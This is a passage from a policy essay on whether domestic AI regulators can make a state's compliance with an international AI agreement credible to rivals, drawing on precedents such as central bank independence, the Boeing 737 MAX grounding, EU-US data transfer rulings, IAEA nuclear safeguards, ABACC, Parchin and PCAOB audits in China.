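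Majone's argument suits a body that makes the relevant decisions itself. A central bank sets the interest rate, whereas an AI inspectorate that only writes reports leaves the government free to start a forbidden training run and accept the embarrassment. Delegation would reassure a rival more if large training runs legally required the regulator's licence. It would reassure the rival further if private firms ran the data centres and would refuse to proceed without one, though a defence ministry with its own chips could ignore the requirement.

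In *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* (2002), Lawrence Broz argued that a declaration of central bank independence convinces people only where the political system is transparent. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a central bank is independent, because a minister can pressure its governor privately by phone. In a transparent system, opposition politicians and journalists would notice the interference and object publicly. A government in an opaque system needs a promise that people can check, such as a fixed exchange rate. Using data from the 1970s to the 1990s, Broz found that opaque systems were more likely to fix their exchange rates, and that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation only in transparent systems.

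If Broz is right, a statute that protects an AI regulator adds little credibility in a country where nobody could report that the government had broken it. Delegation would then depend on the same openness as audience costs, so a rival should be wary of counting the two as separate evidence. AI regulation also has no equivalent of monthly inflation figures, which let investors judge a central bank by its results even if they know nothing about its governors.

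Regulators can also lose their legal protection, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did in June 2026, though the Supreme Court preserved the Federal Reserve's. A legal commentary that Huxiu republished in July interprets the Federal Reserve ruling as a policy judgement presented as a historical argument. On this reading, the justices feared a financial panic if the public came to believe that politicians controlled monetary policy. No one can rely on markets to react as quickly to interference with an AI inspectorate.

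### People who could talk

A large project in an open society stays secret only if many people keep quiet, including engineers, auditors, suppliers, judges and legislators. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A rival that initially put the probability of cheating at 0.30 could lower it to about 0.14 after a year of silence, about the same drop as a clean report from the good regulator produced in the earlier example.

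The result depends heavily on how many people know. If the government confines the secret to 50 people, the chance of a leak in a year falls to about 5 per cent, and silence lowers the rival's belief only to 0.29. People cleared for secret work also differ from a random sample of citizens because they have agreed to keep secrets, face prison for breaking that agreement, and in many cases believe in the project.

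American surveillance shows that a single insider can expose one of a government's most closely held programmes, but also that judges and legislators can keep it secret for years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans in bulk. A secret court had been approving the collection since 2006, and some members of Congress knew about it. A rival would need to learn about a forbidden training run in less than the seven years it took for this programme to be exposed.

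Seven months after the disclosure, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal body whose members may read classified files, reported on the programme. It concluded by three votes to two that the collection had no sound basis in the law the government had cited, and should end. This is one of the closest examples of what defenders of domestic regulators have in mind, because an official body examined its own government's secret intelligence work and published an adverse report. However, the programme was already public by then, so the report is good evidence that the board was willing to criticise the government but little evidence of whether it would have revealed a programme that nobody outside government had heard of.

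Openness also produces false alarms. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999) that open societies can make crises worse because they give foreign observers too much to interpret. Legislators posture, officials contradict each other, and newspapers give more space to belligerent remarks than to conciliatory ones, so a foreign government that already expects the worst can easily find quotations that seem to confirm it.

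Suppose that in the leak example there is also a 30 per cent chance each year of a serious but false allegation, whether or not the state is cheating. A year with no allegation is as reassuring as before, but even a compliant state now has only a 70 per cent chance of such a year. In the other years, an allegation raises the rival's belief that the state is cheating from 0.30 to about 0.51. An honest, open state would therefore regularly come under more suspicion than it started with because of false allegations by its own press and politicians.

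A regulator with access could help by investigating such allegations and publishing what it found. The rival would still need some reason to believe the regulator, but could compare specific claims with its own intelligence, as the Americans did with the detailed Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, China has relied on an American regulator for aircraft safety, where mistakes can kill Chinese citizens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of Boeing's aircraft, and China's aviation authority, like most others, largely based its own approvals on that work instead of repeating it. Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks AI could follow this precedent. In *Assuring Intelligence*, he attributes America's lead in aviation to independent crash investigations and protected reporting of near misses,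 which persuaded foreign carriers to adopt American standards. He contrasts this with China's state certification of AI, which he says is not credible to buyers in Europe and other allied markets.

In March 2019 foreign regulators' reliance on the FAA broke down within a day. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. The same model had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On 11 March China's aviation regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, citing similarities between the two accidents. The FAA's acting head said the next day that the agency's review gave no basis for a grounding. European regulators grounded the aircraft anyway, and the United States followed on 13 March.

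China had an incentive to embarrass Boeing because it was in a trade war with the United States. But so many other governments grounded the aircraft that politics can't be the main explanation. A congressional investigation later found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had overseen them poorly. The FAA's weakness was its dependence on Boeing, which was not obvious to foreign regulators from the agency's public standing.

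Regaining trust took much longer than losing it. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. China's authority waited until December 2021, after its own evaluation and test flights, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the model again until January 2023. Nguyen does not discuss these events, which only partly fit his argument. Even a rival had accepted a respected regulator's findings, but it gave them little weight once there was physical evidence against them.

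The case is much weaker evidence about arms control than about safety. Washington gains nothing when a Chinese airliner crashes, so Beijing never had to ask whether the American government wanted the FAA to deceive it. Accidents also eventually reveal that an aircraft is unsafe. A secret training run produces no such evidence, so a rival that had wrongly trusted a regulator about one might discover the mistake only when it faced the finished model.

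### European courts and American privacy oversight

The European Union has examined the independence of American oversight bodies more closely than any other foreign authority has, and it has done so in public. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad freely if the European Commission decides that the destination protects the data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. The Commission has made that decision for the United States three times. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the first two in cases that began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

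The second of these judgments, known as *Schrems II*, came in July 2020. The United States had set up an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance by American intelligence agencies. The judges noted that the Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson, and they found no special guarantee against dismissal. The ombudsperson also could not issue decisions binding on the agencies. The judges also found that American surveillance law allowed more collection than was strictly necessary.

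The United States changed how it handles complaints about its intelligence agencies after a foreign court found its rules on appointments and dismissals inadequate. An executive order by President Biden in 2022 limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the agencies. The European Commission approved the new arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. This is evidence that legal protections can matter to foreign audiences as well as domestic ones.

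Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision, arguing that the new review court depended on the executive. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the General Court found that the review court was institutionally separate from the officer whose decisions it reviews and that the executive order clearly protected its judges from government influence. The attorney general appoints those judges after consulting the PCLOB, the board that had criticised the NSA in 2014. Nash (2025) explains in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* that the General Court was reassured that the board had to be bipartisan and could not include serving members of the government.

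By then the board was no longer bipartisan in practice. President Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without the quorum it needs to act. The General Court did not take this into account because it judged the Commission's decision on the facts of 2023. Nash regards that as normal in a lawsuit that seeks to annul a decision. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, objects that the Court of Justice had previously assessed such decisions on the law and facts at the time of the appeal. Either way, a rival worried about its security would be unlikely to rely on a two-year-old description of an institution.

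The General Court noted that the Commission may amend or repeal its decision at any time if American protections weaken, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*. Some lawyers thought they had already weakened enough to justify this. When the president also dismissed two FTC commissioners, Berin Szóka of the think tank TechFreedom wrote that ending both bodies' independence probably doomed the framework, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risk*.

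Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the summary in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists four grounds. The first concerns the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges. In the second, Latombe disputes that an executive order, rather than a law, is enough to establish a proper tribunal. The appeal was still pending in mid-November 2026.

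*Trump v. Slaughter* has opened a new dispute over the framework, because the FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under it. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and asked the Commission to withdraw it (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, was more restrained. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), she pointed out that the Commission had expressly relied on FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal, and asked it to assess closely whether the ruling affects the framework.

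Legal commentators disagree about how far the damage goes. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) argues that the power to dismiss commissioners is enough to end the FTC's independence by European standards. However, it also argues that the ruling does not prevent a president from binding the executive by an order that stays in force until someone publicly repeals it. A new order could therefore restore some of the protection. IAPP's opinion article *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* similarly rejects the claim that the ruling brings down the Data Protection Review Court. But such orders rely on the president's good faith. The dismissed Democrats maintain that their removal violated the order that was supposed to bind him, and as of August an appeals court had paused that dispute.

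The officials who run the framework seem unworried. At a conference in November 2026, an American official said he saw no practical effect from the ruling, and a Commission official said the matter was under "ongoing assessment" (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The Commission official added that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework. Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge in August but had not yet filed it.

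European institutions drew different conclusions from the same facts, largely in line with their responsibilities. The Commission, which has a large trading relationship to protect, has been satisfied every time, while the Court of Justice, which does not have to manage that relationship, has twice been dissatisfied. A rival government would face similar pressures, and its trade ministry might be readier than its generals to accept a foreign regulator's assurances.

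Verfassungsblog suggests treating the obstacles that democracies place on data transfers as a measure of how much they trust each other's commitment to law and rights, but this measures trust only among friendly states. European governments share intelligence with the United States and depend on it for defence, so they could leave a doubtful arrangement in place for years while lawyers argued about it. The European judges were also deciding whether American rules were adequate as written. They did not investigate what the NSA was collecting, which is the kind of question a rival would need a regulator to answer.

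### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union had no body that could pass a European court's test of independence, but in 1986 it made a claim more credible by admitting American monitors. It had stopped nuclear testing the year before and was urging the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could adequately verify a test ban. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed that each side's scientists could monitor the other's test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, negotiated the agreement with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

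By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, and they soon had three stations around the main Soviet test site, each about 200 kilometres away. The American government had never had instruments so close. The recordings showed that seismic waves travelled very clearly through the region's rock, so stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than many people had assumed. The project also undermined the common belief that Moscow would never allow such monitoring.

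Soviet scientists persuaded people by letting American seismologists bring American equipment and take the data home, not by their own assurances. In the same year, other Soviet officials gave Matthew Meselson a detailed but false account of the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Meselson and the seismologists were all private American scientists with no power to compel anything, but the seismologists could measure for themselves, while Meselson had to rely largely on what his hosts chose to tell and show him.

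The monitors were foreign to the state they monitored, so their success supports external verification but offers little direct evidence that domestic regulators can earn trust abroad. The Academy's role was to arrange access, and it could do so only because the Soviet leadership wanted it to. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. The US government did not treat the private data as a substitute for official checks. In 1988 the two governments ran their own joint experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

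Still, the Academy played a role that a controlled domestic body can play elsewhere. Its scientists knew their American colleagues, spoke the same technical language and could present the idea to their own leaders as science, whereas an official American demand for inspectors might have looked like spying. China's AI Safety and Development Association has similar contacts abroad and a similar lack of independence. Washington would put little trust in its assurances about a military project, but the association might be a useful host for people Washington trusts more.

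### Trust that runs one way

Senior members of the Chinese Communist Party can turn against a leader who damages the country's interests, so a leader who had publicly promised something to Washington might fear their reaction if it went wrong. But foreigners see little of this pressure, and a threat of punishment they can't observe gives them no reason for confidence. Party elites might also object more to a leader who kept an AI agreement that hurt China's interests than to one who quietly broke it.

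Insiders in China sometimes expose official lies. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the health minister had admitted. Within two weeks the minister and the city's mayor had lost their posts, and the official count in the capital had risen from 37 cases to 339. Jiang had to go outside official channels, and any doctor in the affected wards could see the epidemic he described. An engineer at a closed military laboratory would have fewer colleagues to confirm the story and much more to fear.

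Broz's argument suggests that Beijing would do better to make promises outsiders can check than to copy Western statutes. China kept its currency at about 8.28 to the dollar for years before July 2005, and traders could believe in the rate without believing that the central bank, which answers to the government, was independent. If China made a comparable promise about AI, outsiders could measure whether it was being kept, and the regulator would only maintain the measuring instruments.

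Some Chinese observers seem to notice institutional differences in the United States, despite the tendency to see opponents as united. The commentary that Huxiu republished warned Chinese companies that, after *Slaughter*, the FTC's enforcement priorities would follow the White House, and that they should expect less predictable treatment and more enforcement aimed at particular countries. That warning makes sense only if the FTC's independence had previously offered foreign companies some protection. The commentary shows that the relevant facts reach Chinese readers within weeks, but it was advice to businesses, and Chinese security officials may not think the same way.

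Suppose China found American oversight fairly convincing and the United States found Chinese oversight worthless. An agreement could not rest on that alone, because American openness reassures China but gives the United States no information about what China is doing. In the earlier model, suppose each side initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to the other cheating. Each would lose four times as much from being cheated as it would gain from mutual compliance, so it is willing to stay in the agreement only while that probability is below 0.20. A clean report from a good American regulator lowers China's estimate to 0.13, so China stays. The United States leaves, because a clean report from a controlled Chinese regulator does not change its estimate of 0.30.

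Extra evidence about China could close the gap. If an outside check with an even chance of detecting a breach found nothing, America's estimate of the probability that China is in breach would fall to 0.18, just low enough to keep America in the agreement. China would then face more foreign inspection or monitoring than the United States. Beijing could reasonably see that as unequal treatment, and Washington could reply that American courts and newspapers already expose it to more scrutiny than any inspector would. Both complaints have some force, and neither government would find it easy to defend the agreement at home.

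The imbalance may also be smaller than Americans tend to assume. The evidence that makes American oversight convincing is mostly about companies and civilian agencies, but Beijing would worry most about classified projects. Foreigners can see very little of those in either country, so the United States might need to offer China much the same outside checks on them that it wanted from China.

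## Agreements that use national inspectors and check their work

A government that doubts a rival's inspectors can still make some use of their reports if outsiders test part of the work. Several agreements already operate this way, with national inspectors doing most of the routine work. The oldest large example is the system meant to keep civilian nuclear material out of bombs.

### Nuclear safeguards

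Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections follow a model agreement, INFCIRC/153 (available online from the Federation of American Scientists). Paragraph 7 requires each state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies that system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

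To account for its nuclear material, a plant adds what it received to its opening stock, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with what its staff can find. If the books show 510 kilograms and the count finds 507, the three-kilogram difference is "material unaccounted for", which could be due to theft or imprecise scales. The state reports the figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the records, measure some of the material again and take duplicate samples. They can also install seals and cameras if the state has agreed to them.

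Random selection gives a small team of outside inspectors a good chance of detecting false records. Suppose a plant has 100 containers and the state has falsified the records for five of them. Inspectors who measure 20 containers at random have a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, and with 45 containers the chance is about 95 per cent. But the inspectors need a list to sample from, which the national system supplies.

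The quality of the national system also affects how much the IAEA inspects. Paragraph 80 caps inspection at each facility. For a large plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is 30√*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the greater of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, measured in a unit that gives more weight to material more useful in weapons. A plant with an *E* of 400 could receive up to 600 person-days a year. Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when it decides how much of the cap to use, including how effective the state's accounting system is and how far facility operators are "functionally independent" of it.

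This means independence from the operators, not from the government. A ministry that could dismiss all its nuclear accountants would still meet the standard if the people running the reactors did not also keep the national accounts. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the mid-1970s, treated it as obvious that a government body would enforce the rules. An expert group that met in Tokyo in 1973 concluded that the national systems were aimed at diversion by operators, individuals or groups within the state. Detecting diversion by the government itself was the IAEA's job, and the article said this responsibility "cannot be transferred".

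A good national system could still earn a state lighter inspection. If the state's inspectors continuously verified the operators' accounts, the IAEA would check the stock less often and would only have to be able to detect larger amounts of missing material. If the national inspectors' work deteriorated, the IAEA could increase its own inspections again. According to the article, though, nobody had quantified how much a stricter national system improved the IAEA's conclusions.

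Under paragraph 81, the IAEA must also consider how well a state's reports have matched the agency's own measurements. Over the years, these comparisons produce a record of the national system's accuracy on the subject of the agreement itself. A government would find this record much harder to stage than a few small confessions, because outsiders choose and measure the items.

The agreement gives a rival less than it might want in other respects. The IAEA may not share what it learns with other states, except for what its Board of Governors needs, so a rival mostly sees conclusions and has to trust the IAEA's judgement. A state can also object to particular inspectors, and it can withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, without revealing anything classified about the project.

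### Iraq's hidden programme

These checks test whether a state's declaration is correct, not whether it is complete. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program alongside the declared facilities that the IAEA was inspecting.

Iraq had a safeguards agreement of this kind. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its weapons programmes to inspectors with much wider powers. These inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators that most Western experts had thought obsolete. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment away.

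Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to buildings that inspectors visited regularly. Under INFCIRC/153, routine inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state have agreed on. The formula for inspection effort made the problem worse, because the maximum amount of inspection rises with the amount of material a state declares. A facility with very little material gets at most one routine inspection a year, and an undeclared one gets none. Much of the IAEA's effort therefore went to countries with large civilian industries, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada.

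The earlier probability model shows how much undeclared sites matter. Suppose a rival puts the chance of cheating at 0.30, and inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false records at declared sites. If every cheating state falsified those records, a clean result would lower the rival's estimate to 0.02. If half of cheating states used undeclared sites instead, the estimate would fall only to 0.18, and if nine in ten did, only to 0.28.

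The reforms strengthened international inspectors, because a better national accounting system would not have helped when the government running it was hiding the programme. INFCIRC/153 had always covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, and in 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections to look for anything a state had left out of its declaration. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which states provide more information and inspectors can visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work.

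### Rivals, suspects and auditors

Other agreements divide the work between national and foreign staff differently.

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who checks the inspectors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil and Argentina, since 1991 | Brazilians in Argentina and Argentines in Brazil | The IAEA, with its own inspections | Both systems still operate |
| Parchin, Iran, 2015 | Iranian staff took the samples | The IAEA monitored them and analysed the samples | The results did not support Iran's account |
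| Auditors in China, since 2022 | An American board, with help from Chinese regulators | The US securities regulator oversees the board | The board got access and found serious faults |
| Climate reports after Copenhagen, 2009 | Each developing country's own agencies | Foreign experts read the reports, and other states ask questions | Reviews were slow and mild |

#### Brazil and Argentina

During the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina each secretly built plants that could enrich uranium, and neither accepted full international inspection. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Marco Marzo, an ABACC official, explained how it worked in a mid-1990s talk reproduced in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*.

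ABACC had about 35 part-time inspectors from each country. The two governments suggested names, a commission with two members from each side approved the list, and the secretariat picked a team for each visit. The Brazilian and Argentine inspectors visited sites in each other's countries, usually in pairs. One inspector specialised in nuclear accounting, and the other knew how that type of plant worked and was more likely to notice changes to its design.

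These inspectors would do badly on most tests of formal independence, because governments drew up the lists they were chosen from and many worked in their own country's nuclear industry. But an Argentine inspector had a strong motive to expose a Brazilian bomb programme, and by the logic of Kydd's study of mediators, that motive made it more believable when the inspector reported no violations.

ABACC also had access to military sites, which the model nuclear agreement does not require. Inspectors could arrive unannounced at a Brazilian enrichment plant on a navy base. Marzo admitted that this caused many practical difficulties with military secrets, the chain of command and other installations on the base. Even so, ABACC's inspections rose from 11 in 1992 to 186 in 1994 and totaled 3,000 by 2018, according to its *Messages from the Secretaries*.

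Argentina and Brazil inspect each other, and the IAEA also inspects them under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC that came into force in 1994. The agreement's protocol, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires ABACC and the IAEA to reach independent conclusions while avoiding unnecessary duplication. ABACC sends its inspection reports to the IAEA, which must take ABACC's work into account when it decides how much to inspect. When both need samples, they take them together from the same randomly chosen items.

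Marzo thought the duty to reach independent conclusions conflicted with the duty to avoid duplication. He complained that five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory with a few kilograms of uranium, and that the IAEA brought its own instruments from Vienna when ABACC already had the same kind. He attributed the IAEA's reluctance to coordinate partly to years of difficulty with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA was also taking a long time to decide whether the two countries' first declarations were complete. It had become cautious because South Africa had announced, during a similar check, that it had built and then dismantled nuclear weapons.

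ABACC's inspections reassure Brazil and Argentina about each other, but the two neighbours could agree to overlook each other's secrets, so the IAEA also inspects to reassure everyone else. If either country broke the rules, the IAEA would refer the case to the Security Council, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. Outsiders have still given ABACC some credit. In 2011 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to accept its arrangement with the IAEA as an interim substitute for the Additional Protocol, which neither Brazil nor Argentina had signed.

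ABACC is weaker evidence about hostile powers, because Argentina and Brazil had already become friendlier when they created it. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, both had civilian presidents by 1985, and a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant in 1987. The inspectors helped the two governments maintain trust they had built over the previous decade.

#### Parchin

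Iranian staff took samples in 2015 for an IAEA investigation into whether their own government had worked on nuclear weapons. The IAEA had information that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder, possibly a chamber for explosive tests relevant to a bomb, at the Parchin military complex near Tehran. The agency asked to visit Parchin in February 2012 but did not get in until September 2015.

Accounts differ on how closely the IAEA watched the sampling at Parchin. Western diplomats told Reuters that IAEA experts would be there to oversee the Iranian technicians (Lincoln Daily News, *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*). Iran's atomic energy spokesman said the experts had not been physically present (Associated Press, in Juneau Empire's *UN agency*). *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) described monitoring by video, still cameras and satellite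 positioning. IAEA director general Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iranians had swiped the surfaces but said that his agency had supervised the process and could vouch for the samples.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected its own environmental samples. The samples still counted against Iran, which had said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the laboratory found no trace of explosives or the chemicals used to make them. From this and new satellite images of what looked like the cylinder, the IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account.

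The laboratory also found two particles of processed uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the nuclear deal with Iran, gave the particles more prominence in its summary (FDD, 2016).

Iran's changes to the site in the three and a half years before the visit probably harmed verification more than the use of Iranian technicians did. Satellites photographed Iran replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping away the soil. The IAEA judged that this had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything. Outsiders can get useful evidence from a government's own staff if they choose the sampling points, watch the work and keep control of the samples, but not after the government has had years to clean the building.

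#### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The United States has an explicit rule for deciding how far to rely on a foreign audit regulator. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares in America. Many of those auditors are abroad, where they often have their own regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, published the rule in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules Relating to Oversight of Non-U.S. Registered* (2004). The more independent and rigorous the foreign system, the less inspecting the board does itself.

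As in the nuclear agreement, "independent" here means independent of the people under inspection. The board asks whether auditors have any say over the regulator's appointments, money or daily work. It counts in the regulator's favour if the government alone appoints and removes its leaders, so a regulator under complete political control could do well on this part of the test. The rule suits its purpose of protecting investors from auditors who approve false accounts, but it would be of little use for judging a regulator that had to expose its own government.

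Some commenters on the rule wanted the board to defer entirely to the home regulator. The board refused because foreign regulators do not have its mission of protecting American investors, and it kept the right to take part directly in any inspection. A rival state has the same reason to be cautious, since the other side's regulator does not work for it.

The board could not get far enough with China to decide how much to rely on the local regulator. Most countries came to terms with the board after 2002, but China remained an exception, and in 2009 its securities regulator issued rules that limited American access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Chinese companies kept raising money in New York even though the board could not inspect their auditors.

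In December 2020, Congress passed a law that put pressure on foreign authorities to allow inspections. It requires the board to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting completely, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Under the original law, the SEC would ban trading in the affected companies' shares after three consecutive years without access, according to a statement carried by CCH, a legal publisher. Congress later shortened the period to two years. In 2021 the board determined that it lacked access in mainland China and Hong Kong.

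The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, but that the "real test" would be whether it got that access in practice. China's securities regulator emphasised that it would pass on the documents and assist in the interviews. From September to November, more than 30 American staff reviewed documents and took testimony in Hong Kong, according to CFO Dive, a business news site. In December the PCAOB said it had received complete access and credited the leverage created by the 2020 law, as Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported.

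In their first reports, in May 2023, the inspectors identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they had reviewed at two firms. That November the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Beijing let the inspections continue, even though bad audits are poor publicity for a country's companies.

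However, two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would withdraw their shares from the New York exchange. They cited low trading volumes and the cost of staying listed, and secrecy may not have been the main reason. American inspectors still lost their claim to see the companies' audits. A state that joined an AI agreement could similarly move its most sensitive work out of the category open to inspection.

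American officials still doubt that the access is as good as it looks. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit mainland China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met China's securities regulator and a vice finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side again said it would not lower its standards for inspections in China.

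The agreement has lasted four years, so China can accept American inspectors on its territory if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. But company accounts are much less sensitive than military computing. Washington also controlled access to the New York stock market, which Chinese companies badly wanted, and an AI agreement has no obvious equivalent.

#### The Copenhagen compromise

China and the United States had almost the same dispute at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. China had promised to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. It wanted its own agencies to check its progress, and considered that outside review of measures it paid for itself would infringe its sovereignty. President Obama replied that an agreement without a way to check that countries kept their commitments would be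 empty words. His secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had just made American support for $100 billion a year in climate finance conditional on transparency from the major economies.

Obama and Premier Wen Jiabao settled the wording on the last day, in a meeting with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Developing countries would verify their own actions and report the results every two years. The text also provided for "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Actions that received foreign money would face international verification, so the country paying could demand closer checks, as with the auditors.

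The phrase was vague enough for both governments to claim success, and negotiators spent the next two years deciding what it meant. They settled on a process in which a team of foreign experts analysed each country's report and other governments could then question the country at a workshop. The experts could not judge whether a country's policies were appropriate, and the process carried no penalties. China submitted its first report under the new system in January 2017, with emissions figures for 2012.

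China's domestic statistics still proved useful to outsiders. In 2012 researchers led by Dabo Guan added up the energy figures that Chinese provinces had published and compared them with the national total. The provincial figures implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 than the national figures did. In 2015 new official data showed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than the government had disclosed. The government had published enough detail for others to see that something was wrong without foreign inspectors, and its own statisticians later produced the correction.

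The Paris Agreement of 2015 later put rich and poor countries under a common reporting system with expert review, though developing countries have some flexibility and the reviews are still meant to be non-punitive. Mild review may be tolerable for climate promises because a country that secretly burns extra coal does not gain a sudden advantage over its rivals. A government that feared a rival was secretly gaining a military lead would want stricter checks.

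### What good national inspectors change

In these agreements, a good domestic body reduces outside inspection or tells outside inspectors where to look, but seldom replaces them. The nuclear and audit rules both allow less foreign inspection when the national body is good. Provincial coal figures and lists of nuclear material gave outsiders something specific to check. The Copenhagen system came closest to letting national bodies check themselves, and it was also the agreement where cheating would have harmed a rival least.

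These agreements are evidence against the claim that national inspectors are worthless to foreigners, but they give little support to the stronger claim that a regulator can earn trust abroad by being independent of its own government. The nuclear and audit rules reward independence from operators and accounting firms, respectively, and outsiders guard against possible government cheating by taking their own measurements. The designers therefore didn't have to decide whether a national inspector would defy a minister, and the record of these agreements can't show whether one would.

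Reducing outside inspection when a country's own inspection is good can also be risky. National inspectors want to catch a plant manager who steals plutonium, so foreign inspectors can sensibly do less of that work. But if the government itself might be cheating, an impressive national system may be part of the deception, and a government planning a breach would have a reason to build one to reduce foreign inspection. Any reduction in outside inspection should therefore depend on the kind of violation. An AI agreement could rely more on each side's regulator to check private companies while keeping full outside checks on government projects.

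### Certifying national AI regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how national regulators oversee AI. It would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models, so its auditors would check whether a country's regulator had adequate rules and enforced them. Member states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

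The model comes partly from aviation. Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited governments' oversight of airlines instead of the airlines themselves. In 2015 it found serious weaknesses in how Thailand had licensed its carriers. ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

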